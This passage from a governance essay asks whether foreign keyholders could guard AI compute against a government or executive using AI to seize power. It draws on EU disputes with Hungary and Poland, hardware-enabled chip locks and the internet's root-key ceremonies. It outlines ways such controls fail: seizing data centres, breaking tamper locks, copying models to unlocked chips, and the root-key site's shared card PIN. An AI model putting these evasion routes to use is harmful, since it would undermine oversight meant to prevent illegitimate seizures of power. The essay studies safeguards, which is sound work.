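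Surveys could help if they started earlier. Both Polish experiments questioned people years into the dispute, when most had made up their minds. A study that followed the same voters from before a freeze until after the next election would show whether any changed sides and, if so, whether they had heard of the freeze by then.

To test whether pressure preserved institutions, researchers need evidence of what the old governments decided not to do. Cabinet papers might show that ministers dropped a plan to remove judges because the Commission had written to them or the court had ruled against another country. But the new governments in Warsaw and Budapest now control many of those papers and have an interest in publishing the ones that embarrass their opponents. Court records are less prone to selective publication. Researchers could check whether the judges who returned under European orders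 later ruled against the government in cases about protests, the media or elections, and whether judges appointed through the captured council decided similar cases differently.

After Magyar's election, parliament rushed through the reforms tied to the recovery fund's August deadline, while compliance with the judgments on asylum and on the 2021 law, which had no such deadline, had to wait. The money therefore seems to have affected which reforms a willing government made first. To know whether it affected more than the order, we would have to see what the government does about the remaining judgments once the EU has paid.

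## What the record means for placing AI keyholders under foreign jurisdiction

The idea of AI keyholders comes from people who fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explains why. Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems that obey one person could replace them. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could also reserve the strongest systems for a few people and use them to design weapons or break into military networks.

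### Proposals for shared control

Forethought wants to spread the decisions among more people. An AI company could require several people to approve any use of a model without its safety restrictions, and more people to approve projects that need more computing power. Courts, legislators and ideally allied countries would oversee any single national AI project. Countries could also share decisions by treaty. Forethought's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

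Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking power. It expects some to survive, including government oversight and rules that the technology itself enforces. Its expectation about government oversight looks optimistic after Hungary and Poland, where parliamentary majorities removed much of that oversight within months.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it may do. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips that accept new rules only if several states have signed them. In the basic version, every signatory must agree to a change, and each set of rules expires after a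 period such as three months. If the signatories cannot all agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. The devices were still a concept in mid-2025, when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimated that they needed significant further research.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a more centralised plan, in which the United States and its allies would jointly buy a computing cluster, train a model on it and license organisations in each country to offer access. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) starts from the observation that no organisation controls the whole chain from model to deployment, and instead recommends several partly independent centres of control, each able to act alone.

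The keyholder proposal combines elements of these works. None of them seems to compare the proposal with what European courts and committees achieved in Hungary and Poland. Forethought cites research on how elected governments dismantle democracy, but does not appear to assess how well foreign oversight has restrained such governments.

### Three forms of external anchoring

A country could place its keyholders under foreign jurisdiction by letting them appeal to a foreign court, requiring a foreign body's consent to appoint or remove them, or giving the key to somebody in another country.

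Europe has the most experience with appeals, and that experience suggests an appeal alone would be weak protection. Baka won his case but never got his post back, and the officeholders who did return went back to posts that nobody else had permanently filled.

A technical lock would remove one of the government's main advantages, the ability to replace an official at once. Baka's successor had the full powers of the office from the first day because everyone in the Hungarian courts accepted him as their president. A new keyholder would have no power until the hardware recognised a new key. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the signatories' keys go into each device during assembly, so a government could dismiss a keyholder and still have no working key to give her successor. That delay would give a foreign court time to rule.

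How well foreign jurisdiction protects AI keyholders depends on who can change the list of valid keys. If the government can change it alone, it can remove a keyholder as Hungary removed Baka as Supreme Court president, by changing the rules that protected him. The government could also keep the keyholder and threaten her, for example by sending police to her family. An appeal does little for her if she signs under such a threat.

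Requiring foreign consent avoids the long wait for a judgment, because the government must ask before it acts. The EU similarly protects members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, and no government has yet tried hard to break that protection.

When removals and appointments need a foreign body's consent, a slow response keeps a keyholder in place but leaves a vacant post empty. Poland's presidents kept elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal by not swearing them in, and a foreign body could likewise leave keys unassigned by not acting. A country worried about capture should therefore want foreign consent to removals more than to appointments. But a government could then choose loyal keyholders without foreign consent, and the foreign body would protect them from the next government.

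A foreign body may also have other business with the home state, as the European Commission did when it released money to Hungary the day before a summit about Ukraine. If the body wants something from the government, it may not judge impartially whether that government can dismiss a keyholder.

Holding a key abroad is closest to freezing money. The EU held the funds, so neither Hungary's two-thirds majority nor Poland's Tribunal could release them. Freezing the funds never got a dismissed judge reinstated, but a foreign keyholder would have an easier task, because she would only have to refuse. As long as the lock holds, her refusal would take effect without anyone else having to enforce it.

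Refusal can also hurt people who are not responsible for the dispute, as the freeze did when Hungarian universities lost research grants. A large computing facility may serve hospitals and companies as well as the government. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices could always allow small computations, and could permanently allow any workload the authorities have approved once. They expect such a guaranteed minimum to be very hard to build into early versions.

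### Nine keys, six needed

Suppose a facility has nine keys, five in the home country and four abroad, and runs a sensitive job only if six keyholders approve. A government that has captured all five domestic keyholders still needs one more key, so the four keyholders abroad can stop the job if they all refuse.

Any split of the keys that stops a captured home state from acting alone also lets foreign keyholders block a legitimate one. If *k* of *n* keys must agree, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block a decision, which here is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) The home country holds fewer than *k* keys exactly when foreigners hold at least *n* − *k* + 1, which is enough to block.

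The number of domestic keys affects how strong each side is. The table assumes that six of nine keys are always needed and that the government controls every domestic key. The last column also assumes that each foreign keyholder has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure or bribery, independently of the others.

| Domestic keys | Foreign keys | Foreign keys the government still needs | Foreign refusals needed to block | Chance that the government succeeds |
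|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | Foreigners cannot block | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | All 4 | 34% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 8% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 of 6 | 2% |

A split of five domestic keys and four foreign ones therefore protects less than it seems to, because the government has to win over only one foreign keyholder. Moving one more key abroad cuts the government's chances of success by about three quarters, and the foreign keyholders still cannot authorise anything without the home country. With six foreign keys they could, and the home country would lose its veto. Four domestic and five foreign keys look like the best split if capture is the main worry, although the public would have to accept that most of the keys are abroad.

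The 10% is only an illustration, and the assumption that keyholders act independently of one another is more doubtful. Four keyholders in one foreign country might all follow their government's wishes, so the keys should be in several countries. Even then, two governments may protect each other, as Hungary's and Poland's did for more than five years under Article 7, and one friendly government abroad would be enough to supply the sixth key.

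The threshold should be a fixed number of keys rather than a share of the keyholders in office. With five domestic and four foreign keyholders, a two-thirds threshold is six keys. If the government suspends two of the foreigners, the threshold falls to five (two thirds of seven, rounded up), and the domestic keyholders can meet it alone. In November 2026 the judges who took over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal reached their quorum in much this way, by leaving three colleagues out of the total.

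The rules must also settle what happens when the keyholders cannot agree. If approvals expire, the four foreign keyholders can close the facility by doing nothing. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the existing rules, which would give the five domestic keyholders the power to keep it open. A captured government could then keep running everything its predecessors had approved, but could not add anything new. How much that matters depends on how broad the earlier approvals were.

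Aarne and Petrie also consider operating licences, without which a device would stop working. They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no state could switch off another's chips out of spite. This gives no protection against a captured government among those states, because it would sign its own licence. Requiring more signatures would better protect everyone else from the users but make it easier to cut users off, so the same set of keys cannot protect both groups well.

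### The internet's root key

A system with keyholders from many countries has been running since 2010 for the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. PTI looks after this key as part of a set of functions known as IANA. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the domain name system.

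IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the private key to be kept inside tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites. Each site has seven officers from outside the organisations that run the root, and three of them must take part before anybody can use the key. Another seven people hold shares of a code that unlocks the backup copies, and five of them must combine their shares to use it.

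IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current keyholders from 17 countries, including Tanzania, Chile, Sri Lanka and China. Of the three from the United States, one is an officer at the eastern site and two hold recovery shares, so Americans cannot reach the threshold in any of the three groups. A Russian officer served from 2010 to 2023.

PTI regularly brings officers together to sign. The 2026 ceremonies included one on 30 April in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026)), and one on 12 August in El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the August meeting's script, computer logs, footage from three cameras and a recording of the live broadcast. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, ICANN also switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 as planned. It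 received reports that the change had affected some systems, but kept its plan to revoke the old key in January 2027.

So volunteers from rival countries can share control of a critical key for 16 years. But the arrangement protects the key from its operator's mistakes and dishonest staff better than from the government of the country it is in. Both sites are in the United States, and PTI's contract does not let it move the work abroad. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the devices. The officers take home only the physical keys to safe deposit boxes inside the building, which contain the smart cards that activate the devices. A government that took over the site could drill the boxes open and use the cards without the officers' knowledge, because the published policy gives the PIN, which is the same for every card.

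The recovery holders keep their shares themselves, which is closer to holding a key abroad. But their shares are needed only if the working devices fail, so the holders cannot stop anyone from using the key. The policy also requires emergency procedures for when too few keyholders can attend.

The operator, PTI, chooses the people who watch it. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, PTI selects the keyholders from volunteers and tries to include many regions and cultures. It may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire one after five years. These powers are reasonable for an operator that wants outsiders to trust it, but a captured operator could use them to replace the outsiders. That would take a few years, since PTI retires no more than one officer at each regular ceremony.

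Before the current single-operator system was built, the US government considered a stronger design. In 2008 it published several options for signing the root. One of them, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the key among two or more operators, all or some of whom would have had to cooperate to sign. If the operators had been in different countries, no one government could have seized a working key.

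George Michaelson, an Australian and one of the Culpeper officers, raised the question of location again in April 2025. In a comment on a review of PTI's work, he praised the staff but objected that the wider community had to accept a decision made 15 years earlier in different circumstances and had no process for revisiting it. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025) records that the review team called the matter out of scope and passed it to ICANN's board. The board approved the team's four recommendations that September, and work has begun on them and on two comments from the report, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, which does not identify the comments. Both sites remain in the United States.

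No government is known to have tried to seize the root key, so nobody has tested how well the foreign officers would protect it. A seized key could also become useless, because it works only while computers around the world are set up to trust it, and their operators could change that. The owner of an AI facility, by contrast, can use what the facility produces without any such acceptance from abroad.

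The root keyholders' task is also much simpler than that of the proposed AI keyholders, who would have to judge what a job is for. The root key may sign only one kind of record, and the officers can check each step against a published script. PTI also has time to plan. Its policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony, and the August 2026 ceremony prepared signatures for the last three months of the year.

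### Where the European comparison fails

The EU could pressure Hungary and Poland because they were members and wanted its money. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are outside the EU and the Council of Europe, and no foreign body pays them anything comparable. They have also been reluctant to accept the jurisdiction of outside courts. In the 1980s the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it there.

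Hungary wanted something the EU had, but with AI the dependence may run the other way, because other countries will want access to the home state's computers and models. If foreign keyholders refuse too often, the home state could cut off their countries. The best counterweight is probably the supply of chips. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no single country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggested that states might deliberately keep it that way. But withholding new chips would not affect those already installed. If installed chips also needed regular renewals from abroad, the pressure would come sooner, but the home state would also have reasons to refuse the arrangement sooner.

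Courts are also too slow to stop misuse as it happens. Even the fastest useful order in the European cases, for Poland's Supreme Court judges, came months after the government had forced them out. Forethought thinks advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Aarne and Petrie doubted in 2025 that anyone could gain a decisive advantage within hours, but a group that needed several weeks would still finish before most courts had scheduled a hearing. A foreign court can help decide who holds a key next year, but stopping misuse within a week requires the computers to refuse requests by default.

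The state where the machines are located can seize them. Hungary could not seize its frozen funds because Brussels held them, but a captured government can send police to a data centre on its own territory. The locks are supposed to disable a device when somebody tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the protection would hold without inspections, and a government that had just seized the building would be unlikely to allow them. Aarne and Petrie also note that a thief may need to break into only one device to copy a powerful model. The copied model can then run on chips that have no lock.

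Placing some of the machines abroad would address the risk of seizure directly. The allied cluster in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could be divided among several countries, so that none of them held enough computing power to train a leading model alone. This would shift the risk more than remove it, since each host could seize its own part, though a part may be worth much less than the whole.

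The European cases are also about governments, but Forethought considers company executives at least as dangerous. A country's own courts and regulators may be enough to stop executives, provided nobody has captured those institutions as well. Keyholders under foreign jurisdiction are most useful where the home government is the threat or is working with the executives.

### Objections and replies

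Voters could object to a veto held by foreign keyholders whom they did not choose and cannot remove. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal made a similar argument about the EU's judges, and it will be stronger here because computing power may decide a country's defence. The usual answer is that the country agreed to the arrangement freely. That answer is more convincing if parliament adopted the arrangement by a large majority, after a public debate and for a limited time. It is also more convincing if the keys cover only a few dangerous uses, such as training models above a certain size or running them without safety restrictions, and if foreign keyholders can block these uses but cannot order any. Polish surveys found that EU sanctions provoked little backlash, but reactions to fines and withheld subsidies are a poor guide to how people would react if foreigners blocked a military project during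 a crisis.

Secrecy may be the hardest practical obstacle. A keyholder who knows nothing about a job cannot judge it, and no defence ministry wants to explain its work to another country. The hardware could reveal a few agreed facts, such as the size of a computation or whether a model had passed a test, and hide the rest. Keyholders could also approve general rules instead of individual jobs. Both approaches would work better for controlling how models are trained than how they are used, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, whether a computation is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the result. Someone could use an approved planning tool to plan a coup without breaking any rule a chip can check. To prevent that kind of misuse, a domestic court with access to secrets may be a better keyholder than a foreigner without such access.

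The country that hosts a foreign keyholder may also put pressure on her. It could tell her to withhold her approval until the home state makes a trade concession, much as Orbán used his vetoes in the EU. If every key were needed, as every vote is at the breach stage of Article 7, one government could block every decision. If six of nine keys are enough, blocking a decision takes four refusals, and if those four keyholders are in different countries, four governments have to cooperate in the blackmail. Thresholds defend well against this kind of pressure, but less well against a host that orders its keyholder to approve whatever a friendly government wants.

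A state can also leave the treaty. Britain had its veto under the Quebec Agreement for less than five years, and gave it up in a new arrangement with the United States in January 1948. Hungary and Poland stayed in the EU and the Council of Europe throughout their disputes, but they valued membership highly. A technical lock has an advantage over a legal promise in this case, because chips would still require the foreign signatures after their owner had renounced the treaty. The state would have to break the locks or build new chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect the delay to give other countries warning. They also see a danger that a state could secretly learn to defeat the locks and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving every other country bound by them.

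The last objection is that strong protection can keep a corrupt or incompetent keyholder in place, as it let Latvia's central bank governor, later convicted of bribery, return to work. Key systems can handle this problem better than central banks can. If authorisation requires a fixed number of keys, a suspended key counts as a refusal, so a government that suspends keyholders makes it harder to authorise anything. The government can therefore be given the power to suspend a keyholder quickly, on modest evidence, while appointing a replacement requires a foreign body's consent. A government could still abuse this power to paralyse the facility, but that would not help it use the facility's computers to stage a coup.

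Nobody has an equally good answer for keyholders whom a captured government appointed before it lost power. The next government would want to remove them, but would face the same protection that was meant to stop its predecessor. An argument like the one over ending the terms of Hungary's Fidesz-era officeholders would then take place before a foreign body that could veto the result. In the meantime, the loyalists could use their keys to block the new government, and with five domestic keys out of nine, four loyalists would be enough to do so.
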